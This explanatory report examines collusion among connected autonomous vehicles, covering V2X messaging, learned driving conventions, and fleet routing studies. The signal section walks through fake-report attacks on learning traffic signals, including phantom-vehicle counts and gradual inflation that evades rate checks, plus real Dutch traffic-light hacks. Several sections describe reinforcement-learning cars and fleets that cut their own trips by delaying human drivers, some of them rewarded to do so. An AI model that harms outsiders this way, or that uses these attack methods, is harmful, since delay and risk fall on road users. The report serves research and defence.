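# Collusion and Unintended Coordination Among Connected Autonomous Vehicles

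## Connected vehicles and the meaning of collusion

A connected autonomous vehicle drives itself for some or all of a journey and exchanges data by radio with its surroundings. Engineers call the radio link V2X, for vehicle-to-everything communication. It covers messages to other vehicles (V2V), to roadside equipment such as traffic signals (V2I) and to wider networks. A car can use it to get information that its own cameras and radar cannot pick up, such as a queue round a bend, and several cars can use it to coordinate their driving. Usually that is the purpose of the technology. But vehicles that coordinate can also save time by delaying other people, and if they learn from experience, they may start doing this without any engineer having planned it. Most of the evidence on that possibility comes from simulation and theory, and little comes from real traffic.

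### What the messages carry

V2X messages differ in how far they commit the sender. In the most basic ones, a car broadcasts only its current position, speed and heading. European standards call this a Cooperative Awareness Message, and American standards call it a Basic Safety Message. *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024), a preparatory study by the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), classes such broadcasts as status-sharing, along with warnings of sudden events, such as a lane closure after an accident, and reports of objects detected by the sender's sensors. Object reports let a car know about road users who have no radio. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation*, an entry in an EU-funded glossary, gives the example of roadside equipment at a crossing that tells nearby cars a pedestrian is approaching.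 In the United States, *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sets out the message format for these object reports.

Other messages announce the path a car plans to take, like a more detailed turn signal, without requesting any action from other road users. ETSI argues for these messages because road users cannot observe one another's plans, so they drive more slowly and wait for larger gaps than they need to.

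A car can request that another open a gap, or offer to open one itself, and the receiver can accept, refuse or propose something else. ETSI describes several levels of this negotiation, from a plain yes or no to rounds of proposal and counter-proposal among several vehicles. In one variant, the receiver changes the path it was already broadcasting instead of sending a separate reply, and the requesting car treats the change as consent. ETSI goes beyond requests to include prescriptive messages, which let a party with special permission, such as the police or a rescue service, direct vehicles to clear a corridor.

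Connected vehicles need some basis for trusting the messages they receive. In the American system, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security* (2024), a device signs its messages with a digital certificate, and receivers ignore any message without a valid one. Vendors can enrol a device only if it meets set security requirements. The certificates rotate regularly so that nobody can track a car by its signature. For uses that require giving up privacy, such as requesting priority at a traffic signal, the device uses an identity certificate instead, according to a University of Virginia fact sheet.

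A certificate proves that a message comes from an enrolled device, but not that its content is true. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024), from an association of car and telecoms companies, lists as one example a transmitter that invents "ghost vehicles" using properly generated messages, which separate checks have to detect. A certificate also doesn't control what cars do with accurate information, so two enrolled cars can send each other only true messages and still squeeze out a third car.

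### How far deployment has got

For two decades, the United States planned to connect vehicles using DSRC, a short-range relative of Wi-Fi. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the airwaves, has now settled on C-V2X, which derives from mobile-phone technology. One reason given in FCC (2024) is that the services planned for DSRC had not materialised in 20 years. Under the instructions in FCC (2025), newly registered roadside units must use C-V2X, and the remaining DSRC units must stop operating on December 14, 2026. 5GAA's *5.9 GHz Second Report and Order* (2025) explains that C-V2X equipment the FCC had already approved under waivers may stay in use.

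American deployment consists largely of regional projects. In April 2026 the vendor OmniTrust (2026) announced one for 750 intersections around Phoenix, combining direct radio with the cellular network. It starts with signal priority for authorised vehicles and safety messages to drivers and road workers. The figure of 750 comes from the company that won the contract and does not show how many intersections are working. MarketsandMarkets' *V2X Market worth $4.05 billion by 2035* (2026) relays a government update that federally supported sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah had completed two of three readiness demonstrations.

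Public information about Europe and China is vaguer. In *V2X explained*, a 2026 survey for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Shivam describes Europe as fragmented, with mostly DSRC-type equipment and spectrum rules that allow both technologies. MarketsandMarkets expects mass deployment of the newer cellular radio in Europe between 2026 and 2029, and credits China's "vehicle-road-cloud" programme with speeding up C-V2X. The firm sells market forecasts, so these claims indicate a general direction at best. Its estimate of half a billion dollars in V2X sales for 2026 suggests that the business is still small.

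Negotiation between cars is further off than any of this. *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu, 2026) describes a test in which one vehicle sent a message asking to move into another's lane, and the other slowed to open a gap. The test succeeded, but it used a prototype on a proving ground and followed a European standard that the paper describes as still in progress. ETSI expects vehicles of very different abilities to share the road for a long time. This partial adoption, in which some vehicles have V2X or automation and others do not, matters for most of the cases below because it creates outsiders.

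Robotaxi fleets, meaning vehicles that one operator runs, usually on the same software, can also communicate through the operator's servers. The cars can report to the servers over the mobile network, and the servers can send back routes or instructions, without any message passing directly between two cars. ETSI describes a similar design concept, in which a central system proposes manoeuvres to selected vehicles, which may decline. According to ETSI, such a system has no sensors of its own at the scene and depends on a heavy flow of data from vehicles and roadside equipment. The concept does not establish how today's robotaxi companies communicate with their cars. Communication through servers would be harder for outsiders to check, because it is normally private, whereas a compatible receiver nearby can pick up a V2X broadcast.

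### Learning to act together without messages

Cars can also learn to act together without sending each other messages. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that have earned higher rewards.

Take a car that is learning, in simulation, to cross a junction without signals while another car approaches from the side. It can go or yield. The designer has set a reward of −1 for every second lost and −500 for a crash. For each action the software keeps an estimate of the reward to expect, and after every attempt it moves that estimate part of the way towards the result:

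new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward received − old estimate)

Here α is the learning rate, say 0.1. If the estimate for yielding is −4 and the car yields and loses 6 seconds, the new estimate is −4 + 0.1 × (−6 + 4) = −4.2. Over thousands of attempts, the estimates settle near the true averages, and the car takes the action with the higher estimate. Real driving software handles long sequences of decisions and uses much more information about the scene, but the same principle applies.

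Suppose that a car always loses 6 seconds by yielding and loses nothing by going, unless the other car goes too, in which case they crash. If the other car goes with probability *p*, the average reward is −500*p* for going and −6 for yielding. Going is the better choice when *p* is below 0.012, that is, when the other car yields more than 98.8% of the time. The reward doesn't include the other car's delay, so that delay has no effect on what the learner learns to do.

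If the other car also learns by the same rule, this becomes multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each learner is part of the others' environment. Both cars crash often at first, so both learn to yield. Each car can then go safely because the other is yielding. If the car from the north happens to try this first, it gets through and learns to keep going. The car from the east crashes if it tries the same, so it returns to yielding. The cars have settled on "north goes first", though no engineer wrote that rule and neither car sent it to the other. If the east car had tried first, the rule would have been "east goes first". The rule lasts because neither car can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

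This toy case leaves out a lot, but research on simple simulated agents points to the same conclusion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, cites work by Köster and colleagues in which such agents learned conventions and switched between them, sometimes to the detriment of their own objectives. The survey also explains that two systems' decisions can become correlated only if information reaches both, for example through a message or a common cause. Cars in one fleet have a common cause from the day they enter service because they share the same software and training.

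Conventions learned separately may clash. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American practice of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on a convention of pulling left, which they attribute to India, then had the two models choose actions in the same simulated scenes. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment shows how two systems that each follow a sensible rule can do badly together, but it is small, and a language model that reads descriptions of a scene is very different from a car's control system. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models on these conventions, the experiment also doesn't show how often learners pick up such rules by themselves.

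### Coordination, collusion and two other failures

Coordination is conduct in which one vehicle's actions depend on what others do or are predicted to do. The term is neutral and covers both a negotiated merge and the north-first habit. Emergent coordination arises in training or use without a designer having specified it. Collusion is coordination that benefits a group at the expense of outsiders, whether or not anyone intended it. An outsider is any road user not in the group, such as a human driver, a pedestrian or another company's car.

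Leaving intention out of the definition is open to objection, because in ordinary speech people collude on purpose and usually in secret, and competition law has its own narrower meaning. Hammond and colleagues, who define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, argue for a looser meaning partly because it is hard to ascribe intent to a basic algorithm and existing law may not cover what such algorithms do. They add that the distinction between explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, where they do not, may also fail for machines that communicate in ways unlike ours. A plainer reason on the road is that a pedestrian kept at the kerb by a line of cars waits just as long whether or not anyone planned it. The drawback of the wide definition is that "collusion" sounds like an accusation, even though finding it in this sense shows only who was harmed,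 not whether anyone is to blame.

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination occurs when systems share an objective but fail to achieve it together. Their example is two autonomous vehicles on the same road, whose objectives are almost entirely shared because a collision would harm both far more than a risky overtaking move could benefit either. Conflict occurs when systems with different but overlapping objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for another. For example, two taxi companies might each send their cars down the same short cut until it jams. Collusion differs from these two failures to cooperate because the systems do cooperate, but in a way we don't want.

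Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems become more capable, because much of it results from poor communication and prediction. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which arise from the systems' objectives and may become worse with greater capability.

Their division is easiest to apply in markets, where we want firms to compete and can treat cooperation on price as suspect. On the road, we want vehicles to cooperate nearly all the time, since they could not merge otherwise. An observer therefore learns very little from seeing that cars are cooperating, and has to look at who is made worse off.

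### Three road users at a junction

In a hypothetical example, two autonomous cars and one human driver meet at a junction, and each waits 10 seconds if there is no coordination. The table shows three possible outcomes if the two cars coordinate, with waits in seconds.

| Outcome | Car 1 | Car 2 | Human driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Benefit to all | 7 | 7 | 8 | 22 |
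| Redistribution | 4 | 4 | 16 | 24 |
| Net harm | 6 | 6 | 25 | 37 |

When the waits fall to 7, 7 and 8, everyone gains, so there is nothing to object to even though the cars gain slightly more than the human. At 4, 4 and 16, the cars together save 12 seconds and the human loses 6. Total waiting falls, and the cars could in principle compensate the human and still come out ahead, but there is no way to make such payments at a junction. At 6, 6 and 25, the cars save 8 seconds and the human loses 15, so the cars gain too little to compensate the human. The second case is redistribution and the third is net harm. Both are collusion as defined above, but they call for different responses because a traffic planner might defend the redistribution and could hardly defend the net harm.

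The outcome the cars learn depends on their reward. Suppose training penalises them for their own combined wait plus λ times the human's wait. With λ = 0, the human's wait is ignored, and the penalties are 8 for redistribution, 12 for net harm, 14 for benefit to all and 20 for no coordination. The cars do best under redistribution, and they do better under net harm than under benefit to all. Benefit to all has the lowest penalty only when λ exceeds 0.75, so the designer has to value a second of the human's time at more than three quarters of a second of the cars' time. When λ is below about 0.53, even net harm has a lower penalty than no coordination.

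Setting λ to 1 counts everybody's seconds equally, and with these numbers the reward selects the benefit to all. If the road layout rules that pattern out, the same reward selects redistribution, because a total of 24 is still lower than 30. A reward based on total time therefore guards against net harm but doesn't protect a particular road user whose loss is smaller than the others' gain.

A researcher's choice of measurement can hide these differences. Average wait falls from 10 seconds to 8 under redistribution, so reporting only the average will show an improvement, and reporting only the connected cars' waits will show one even under net harm. The choice of baseline also matters. If a well-timed signal would have held each road user for 7 seconds, the "benefit to all" pattern saves the cars no time and makes the human wait a second longer.

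For each case below, we need to know what the vehicles shared, and whether they shared it by message, through a server or only through common training. We also need to know what the designers rewarded and whose delay they left out, who gained and who lost, and what baseline the gains and losses are measured against. The losses tend to be the hardest to establish, because a driver or pedestrian without V2X leaves no record of having waited.

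## Vehicles that misreport their numbers to traffic signals

A traffic signal has a limited amount of green time to divide among the roads at a junction. If a car gets more of it by sending the signal false information, drivers on the other roads get less. In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) tested how much a group of cars could gain this way. Their method, CollusionVeh, trained simulated cars to misreport their numbers to a signal controlled by deep reinforcement learning. Later work suggests that the group matters less than it first seemed, because a single car sending false information can do similar damage.

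### How a signal comes to depend on reports

Adaptive traffic signals usually detect cars with cameras, radar or wire loops in the road, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *MDRC*. Connected cars can also report their presence by radio, and a junction without sensors could rely on those reports alone.

Engineers want traffic signals that learn because these signals seem to cut delays. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) compares a learning signal with a well-tuned conventional one that adjusts its timing to the traffic it detects. In a case study of one intersection, delays were 11% to 31% lower with the learning signal, depending on the direction of travel. The paper leaves imperfect data and sensor failures to future work.

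Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, describe a typical learning controller in detail. For each of eight lanes, it receives the length of the queue and the time that the first car has been waiting. Every ten seconds it picks one of eight phases, a phase being a set of movements that can safely have green together. Its reward in training is

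reward = (fall in waiting time) / 200 + (fall in queue length) / 40

where waiting time is in seconds, added up over the first cars in the lanes, and queue length is in vehicles. The controller therefore learns to give green where it will shorten queues and waits the most. If a reported queue does not exist, the controller has no way of knowing.

Such a lie can delay other drivers by more time than it saves the liar. Suppose a simpler controller gives ten seconds of green to whichever road has the longer queue, and one car is waiting on the north road and six on the east road. With honest reports, the east road goes first and the north car waits ten seconds. If the north car reports itself as ten vehicles, it goes first and the six drivers on the east road wait ten seconds each. The lie saves one driver ten seconds and delays the others by a total of 60, because it moves green time away from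 the road with most of the cars.

### The Monaco experiment

Qu and colleagues ran their test in a traffic simulation of Monaco's road network. Of the 493 vehicles, 30 (about 6%) colluded, and each colluder could claim to be up to ten vehicles. The researchers rewarded the colluders for short waits within their group and gave no weight to other vehicles' delays, which corresponds to λ = 0 in the earlier three-car example.

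The colluders' software had three parts. A shared encoder condensed the traffic situation into a short list of numbers. Each car's own network turned this summary into the number of vehicles that car would claim to be. A message module let the colluders exchange information, so one car's claim could depend on what another had encountered.

Training of this kind depends partly on chance, so Qu and colleagues repeated it with five random seeds, the numbers that start the computer's random-number generator. The table shows their averages in seconds. The change for each group as a whole is calculated using the number of vehicles in it.

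| Measure | Honest reporting | Collusion | Change per vehicle | Vehicles | Change for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders' wait | 15.33 | 1.15 | −14.18 | 30 | −425 |
| Others' wait | 25.31 | 40.93 | +15.62 | 463 | +7,232 |
| Others' travel time | 121.84 | 138.1 | +16.26 | 463 | +7,528 |

Collusion caused net harm rather than just redistributing delay. The colluders saved about 425 seconds in total, while the other vehicles waited about 7,200 seconds longer. That is 17 seconds lost for each second gained, or nearly 18 if the outsiders' loss is measured in travel time. The gain and loss per vehicle look about equal, but there were more than 15 outsiders for every colluder.

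The average wait over all 493 vehicles rose from 24.7 to 38.5 seconds, and a city that monitored the whole network could detect the increase. But an operator that monitored only the 30 colluding cars would see their waits fall by more than 90% and might conclude that its software had become much better at driving through Monaco.

The size of the harm is less certain than it appears in the table, because the ratio of 17 to 1 is an average over only five runs, and their results varied a lot. In one run, the outsiders waited less than they did under honest reporting.

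### Did the colluders need to communicate?

The message module is the part of CollusionVeh that most resembles a conspiracy, but it matters least. Qu and colleagues compared the trained group with cars that followed a fixed rule of always claiming to be ten vehicles. Without any training or messages, those cars waited 1.95 seconds on average, achieving about 94% of the trained group's reduction in waiting time.

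Another version lacked only the message module. Its colluders waited 1.24 seconds, compared with 1.15 in the full version, and outsiders waited 35.8 seconds, compared with 40.93. The messages therefore appeared to shorten each colluder's wait by less than a tenth of a second and lengthen each outsider's by about five seconds, but neither difference is large enough to distinguish from chance.

The standard error measures how far an average could be off because it comes from only a few runs. It equals the standard deviation between runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. When comparing two sets of five independent runs, we should treat a difference as more than luck only if it is at least about 2.3 standard errors.

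If the outsiders waited 25.31 seconds, the average under honest reporting, in the run where they came out ahead, the other four runs must average 44.8 seconds for all five to average 40.93. Even if those four runs were identical, the standard error would be 3.9 seconds. The difference of 5.13 seconds between the versions with and without messages would then be only 1.3 standard errors, before accounting for any variation in the version without messages.

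The colluders' average waits with and without messages differ by 0.09 seconds. That would be 2.3 standard errors only if the standard deviation between runs were about 0.06 seconds or less, and the waits varied by more than that. The averages reported in the paper are also inconsistent by about as much as this difference. Its appendix gives 1.06 seconds with messages and 1.34 without. Messages may help a little, but this experiment can't establish that they do.

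A car that always claims to be ten vehicles ignores other cars, so 30 such cars are not coordinating, even though they gain nearly as much as the trained group and have the same motive. CollusionVeh therefore mostly shows that it is dangerous for a signal to accept vehicles' reports unchecked, and is much weaker evidence of what vehicles can achieve by working together.

### Why larger groups gain less per member

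Qu and colleagues found that the benefit of colluding shrinks as more vehicles join. This is to be expected, because a false claim works by making one queue look longer than the others. If four roads each have five cars waiting and one colluder claims to be ten vehicles, the signal receives counts of 14, 5, 5 and 5, and the colluder's road goes first. If every road has one colluder, the counts are 14, 14, 14 and 14, and nobody has an advantage. Green time is limited, so colluders compete with one another for it more as their group grows.

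However, the experiment doesn't clearly show that mechanism. The appendix reports results for different group sizes, using only one seed. As the group grew, the colluders' wait stayed near one second, but their wait under honest reporting fell from 20 to 14.8 seconds. Each member gained less because the larger groups had less waiting to save, perhaps because of which cars happened to be in them. To show competition within the group, researchers would need to enlarge it until the colluders' waits began to rise.

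If the expected mechanism holds, a group that exaggerates its counts has a reason to stay small. Its members would also lose out if other people discovered the trick, because a signal that receives equally exaggerated counts from every road would divide green time as it would with accurate counts.

### A group that researchers designed

Qu and colleagues built collusion into their experiment. They chose the group's members, let them exaggerate their numbers and rewarded them when the group's waits were short. The learning algorithm worked out which claims to make. The experiment shows that a group with this objective can succeed, but it doesn't show that ordinary cars would acquire the objective by themselves.

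It would be more worrying if cars trained only to arrive quickly, and able to choose what they report, learned to lie. The result for the fixed rule suggests that they could learn this easily, because each car benefits from exaggerating whether or not the others do. But an ordinary car broadcasts the position and speed that its instruments measure, and its learning software cannot change the number of vehicles it reports unless someone adds that ability.

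The experiment also tested the attack on only one signal controller, and a controller that weighs queues differently might be easier or harder to deceive. Qu and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2023. By then, the more pressing question was whether an attacker needed a group at all.

### Later attacks with a single reporter

Saleh and colleagues answered that in October 2026, using a simulation of a real junction in Cologne. Their attacker controls the reports from only one road. It knows which phase the signal is showing, but it doesn't know how the controller works and can't observe traffic on the other three roads. It uses the phase information to train a rough copy of the controller, which predicts the real one's choices correctly 79% of the time. It then uses the copy to choose how many phantom vehicles to add, up to ten in each of its road's two lanes.

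Average waiting time in the network rose from 5.3 to 15.4 seconds. It rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds on the three roads without false reports and fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds on the attacker's road. This happened because, as in the example of the north and east roads, the attacker's road got more green time. Its light was green 46% of the time before the attack and 66% during it.

Saleh and colleagues also tested a simpler attacker that always reported the largest queue allowed. It raised the average waiting time to 17.5 seconds, which was at least as harmful as the calculated attack. Full access to the controller's internals added almost nothing when the attacker could only exaggerate its own queue. Random exaggeration did less damage, with an average wait of 9.8 seconds. Constant exaggeration also achieved most of what training could under the fixed rule in Monaco.

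The two experiments differ in how much the liar gains. The Monaco colluders had 15 seconds of waiting to save, whereas drivers on the attacker's road in Cologne had only about two seconds and saved half a second. A selfish driver would hardly bother to lie for so little, but someone who wanted to cause congestion might.

The controller that Saleh and colleagues analysed most closely was among the more vulnerable. When they repeated the attack on five separately trained controllers, it affected all of them, and average waits rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. Even under attack, the learning signal did better than the fixed-time signal used for comparison, where vehicles waited 38.9 seconds. A better fixed timetable might have narrowed that gap, but a city that went back to timers because of the threat could leave the average driver waiting longer than under the attack.

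In *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception* (Li, Zhu and Feng, 2025), one fake car that reported invented detections of other vehicles raised average delay at a learning signal by 62.5%. *Cybersecurity of Next-Generation Traffic Signal Control With CAVs* (Stern and Kiani, 2026) also concludes that signals which learn from cars' reports of their own arrival are vulnerable to false reports.

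### Checking the reports

Qu and colleagues trace the problem to controllers that trust vehicles' reports, and they suggest ways to deploy such signals more safely. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* (2020) had already pointed out that certificates do not solve this problem for traffic signals, so the signal needs some independent evidence that the reported vehicles exist.

Shen, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, get this evidence from roadside sensors, which they use to pick out suspicious vehicles. They then consider what an attacker would be trying to achieve. An attacker who wants to cause congestion would try to increase total delay, which the signal is designed to reduce. A group like the one in Monaco has a different aim, so the check would have to look for cars whose reports repeatedly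 get them a green light. The approach is also limited by sensor coverage. If the sensors can count the whole queue, the signal barely needs the cars' reports, and if they cover only part of it, an attacker can report phantom vehicles in the rest.

Saleh and colleagues suggest some untested checks that need fewer resources. A signal could compare the reports from different roads, or reject a queue that grows faster than real cars could arrive. The second check should catch a car that suddenly reports itself as ten. An attacker could evade it by adding phantom vehicles one at a time, so Saleh and colleagues want researchers to test defences against attackers that adapt to them. For the narrower problem of one vehicle posing as many, *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) proposes that roadside units check whether a vehicle's claimed path lies on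 the road it supposedly used.

MDRC, a system that Li and colleagues built, tries to repair the data instead of identifying the vehicles that falsified it. A model trained on traffic from several cities takes corrupted sensor readings, reconstructs a plausible picture of the traffic, and passes it to the unmodified controller. In simulations based on traffic in Jinan, Hangzhou and New York, MDRC reduced average travel time by 6.77% under attack and by 12.75% when sensors failed, although it didn't help in every combination of attack and controller.

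MDRC has also run for nine hours with physical radars and a commercial signal controller, which suggests it is fast enough for practical use. But it depends on a separate detector to flag suspect data. In their attack tests, the researchers skipped that step and applied the repair directly to data they had corrupted with random noise and with disturbances calculated to mislead the controller. They did not test a group of cars that consistently exaggerated its numbers. Consistent exaggeration may be harder to repair because it looks like a real queue.

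### Signals already in use

Few cities appear to be exposed to the Monaco attack today, since conventional detectors still count most vehicles. Signals that act on messages from road users usually do so to grant priority. The planned Phoenix network, for example, starts with priority for authorised vehicles. In the Netherlands, according to NL Times, smart traffic lights already favour approaching emergency vehicles and buses, as well as lorries in some busy areas.

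Dutch provinces are now extending this to cyclists. DutchNews.nl's *App to give cyclists faster green lights at junctions* (2026) describes a free phone app that notifies a smart traffic light when its user is approaching. A request for priority is simpler than a vehicle count, but the traffic light system still has to determine whether the request is genuine.

*Ethical hackers do not give green light to smart traffic app* (DutchNews.nl, 2020) reports that Wesley Neelen and Rik van Duijn copied the data sent by an earlier Dutch cycling app and used it to simulate a stream of cyclists. The traffic lights did not check the source of the data. In *Hacking Traffic Lights*, van Duijn explained that the attack worked from any location and turned other lights at the junction red, but did not defeat the safeguards against conflicting green lights. The attack is better evidence than a simulation that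 real signals can respond to nonexistent road users. But it involved neither a colluding group nor a learning controller, and it doesn't show that the 2026 app has the same flaw.

DutchNews.nl's *Ready, steady, hack* (2024) reports that another ethical hacker, Alwin Peppels, remotely turned a red light green through the short-range radio system that gives emergency vehicles priority. Tens of thousands of older lights are vulnerable to this attack, and the Dutch authorities are not expected to finish fixing the problem until 2030. Newer lights use other systems and are not affected.

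## Fleets that learn which routes to take

Unlike the colluders in Monaco, who had to send false messages to get ahead, a fleet that chooses its routes well can slow other drivers without lying, because every car that joins a fast road slows the cars already on it. The evidence comes from theory and simulation, not real traffic. Nearly all of the simulations below come from one research group at Jagiellonian University in Kraków, so the results have had little independent checking.

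### Route choice as a congestion game

In a congestion game, people choose among shared resources that get worse as more people choose them. Suppose 40 drivers travel from a suburb to a town by one of two roads. Road A takes 10 + *n* minutes when *n* cars use it. Road B is longer but wide, so it always takes 32 minutes.

Drivers who care only about their own time will keep moving to road A until 22 of them are on it, when it also takes 32 minutes. No driver can then save time by switching roads if no one else does, a state transport researchers call a user equilibrium. All 40 drivers spend 32 minutes on the road, or 1,280 minutes in total, the same as if road A did not exist.

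The system optimum is the split with the lowest total travel time. Each extra car on A adds its own travel time to the total, plus one minute for every car already on the road. The eleventh car adds 21 minutes of its own and 10 minutes for the others, and this total of 31 is less than the 32 minutes it would spend on B. The twelfth would add 22 + 11 = 33 minutes, so it should take B. With 11 cars on A and 29 on B, the total is 1,159 minutes, and nobody travels for longer than at the user equilibrium. But this split doesn't last if drivers choose for themselves, since anyone on B could switch to A and arrive in 22 minutes instead of 32.

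More generally, if a road with *x* cars takes *t*(*x*) minutes, and each extra car raises that time by *t*′(*x*), a selfish driver looks only at *t*(*x*). A driver who cared equally about everyone would look at

*t*(*x*) + *x* · *t*′(*x*)

where the second term is the marginal cost, the extra travel time that one car's presence causes all the others together. If every driver counted the marginal cost in full, or paid it as a toll, their separate choices would produce the system optimum.

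### Why a fleet differs from separate drivers

An operator that wants the lowest total time for its own cars falls between these two cases. If *f* of the cars on a road belong to the fleet, the operator judges the road by *t*(*x*) + *f* · *t*′(*x*), which includes the delay an added car causes to other fleet cars but not to cars outside the fleet.

Suppose 20 human drivers are already on road A and five more cars have to choose a road. The table shows what happens if the five cars are driven by separate selfish drivers, run as one fleet, or directed by a planner who counts everybody's time. Times are in minutes.

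| Who decides | Cars sent to A | Time on A | Total for the five | Total for the 20 humans | Total for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate drivers | 2 | 32 | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Fleet | 1 | 31 | 159 | 620 | 779 |
| Planner | 0 | 30 | 160 | 600 | 760 |

The fleet holds one car back from A because it would slow the fleet's other car there. This saves the fleet one minute and the human drivers 20, although the operator did not consider them. *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games* (Wan, 2012) proves more generally that, on parallel roads that slow down as traffic grows, forming coalitions benefits everyone, and drivers outside a coalition do better than its members.

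The theoretical case for fleets assumes that human drivers always find the quickest road. The benefit disappears if human drivers are using both roads. In the example, any human on B would move to A when the fleet left room there, and A would soon take 32 minutes again.

*Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) models selfish human drivers alongside autonomous cars that take their full marginal cost into account. It derives conditions under which adding such cars lowers total travel time, raises it or leaves it unchanged. Marginal-cost pricing is no longer guaranteed to lead to the system optimum when only some of the cars respond to it. The outcome then depends on how the selfish drivers use the road space that the other cars give up.

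### A coordinated fleet on two roads

Human drivers don't always find the quickest road, and a fleet can take advantage of that. *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulates 1,000 drivers who choose every day between a short road with low capacity and a longer road with higher capacity. With no other traffic, the short road takes 5 minutes and the long one takes 15.

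Each human driver keeps an estimate of how long each road takes and, after a trip, moves the estimate for that road a fifth of the way towards the actual time. Drivers also have fixed personal preferences, so some stay on the long road even when it is slower. After 200 days, a centrally controlled fleet replaces some of the drivers. Its operator knows how travel times depend on traffic, predicts perfectly how many humans will take each road, and decides how many cars to send each way. The fleet's cars drive exactly as human drivers do, so the results depend only on the choice of route.

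The researchers gave the operator five possible goals.

| Goal | What the operator wants | Small fleet | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Short trips for the fleet | Fleet gains, humans lose | Both gain, humans more |
| Social | Short trips for everyone | Fleet loses, humans gain | Both gain if the fleet is very large |
| Altruistic | Short trips for humans | Fleet loses, humans gain | Fleet loses heavily, humans gain |
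| Malicious | Long trips for humans | Fleet gains, humans lose | Traffic can swing back and forth, and everyone can lose |
| Disruptive | Long trips for humans, at limited cost to the fleet | Fleet gains, humans lose | Much the same as malicious |

The selfish fleet's effect reverses when it makes up about 25% of all cars. A small selfish fleet sends every car down the short road. Human drivers' preferences for the long road had left the short one quicker than it would be at a user equilibrium, but the fleet's cars use up that advantage and slow the humans already there. A large fleet doing the same would mostly delay its own cars, so the operator moves some of them to the long road. This brings the whole system closer to the optimum, and the humans who stay on the short road gain the most.

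Getting close to the optimum makes travel times less equal. According to the paper's formulas, drivers who cared only about time would all take about 16.4 minutes at the user equilibrium. At the optimum, the average falls to 14.8 minutes, but the 600 or so drivers on the short road take about 12 minutes and the other 400 take nearly 19. With a large selfish fleet, the slower group is mainly the fleet's own passengers.

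In very heavy traffic, it hardly mattered whether a driver joined the fleet, because both roads were full. Humans did better when their preferences were weaker. If nearly all of them chose the quicker road, even a selfish fleet improved travel times for both groups, which fits Wan's theorem. The theorem and the simulation therefore disagree because they differ in how well people choose their routes. Jamróz and colleagues argue that real drivers are further from equilibrium than the simulated ones and easier to exploit. But the simulated drivers learn only from their own trips, and a real driver with a navigation app has better information. Real fleets also won't predict human choices perfectly.

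In a further experiment, drivers could switch freely between driving themselves and joining the fleet. Fleets with malicious or disruptive goals ended up with a larger share of drivers than those with any other goal, including the selfish one. Slowing outsiders down can therefore be a way to recruit them. The model of how people switch is rough, but it suggests why a company might want to harm other drivers even when this doesn't shorten its own journeys.

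### Learners that don't communicate

A group of cars may be able to gain at other drivers' expense without a central operator. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,200 drivers on the road network of Csömör, a small Hungarian town. Each driver had a fixed start and destination and three possible routes. After 1,000 simulated days, the researchers replaced 377 of the drivers with autonomous cars that used reinforcement learning. For the next 3,000 days only the cars learned, and for the last 2,000 the human drivers adapted too.

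Each car learned separately, from its own trips. The cars did not communicate directly or share what they had learned, but each could observe which routes cars with the same start and destination had chosen in the previous five minutes.

The researchers ran the experiment with six rewards. The table shows how much travel time each group saved compared with the period before the autonomous cars arrived, so negative numbers mean longer travel times.

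| What the cars were rewarded for | Autonomous cars | Human drivers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trips for themselves (selfish) | +4.57% | −0.70% | +0.96% |
| Short trips for themselves and their group | +4.28% | −0.71% | +0.86% |
| Short trips for themselves, long trips for humans | +4.59% | −0.75% | +0.93% |
| Short trips for themselves and for everyone | +4.21% | −0.66% | +0.87% |
| Short trips for everyone | −23.06% | +0.27% | −7.06% |
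| Long trips for humans (malicious) | −36.29% | −5.43% | −15.12% |

Selfish cars gained 4.57% and human drivers lost 0.70%. Rewarding the cars for the group's travel time as well as their own gave nearly the same result. The figures are averages over only three runs, so the small differences among the first four rewards may well be chance. All four rewards include each car's own travel time, and this was enough to produce the whole effect.

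The cars filled the best routes, which pushed some human drivers onto slower ones. Between one start and destination, some human drivers moved to a route that takes 3.2 minutes without traffic, while the alternatives take 1.4 and 2.1 minutes. No car had to plan this or agree to it, just as the fixed rule in Monaco worked without coordination.

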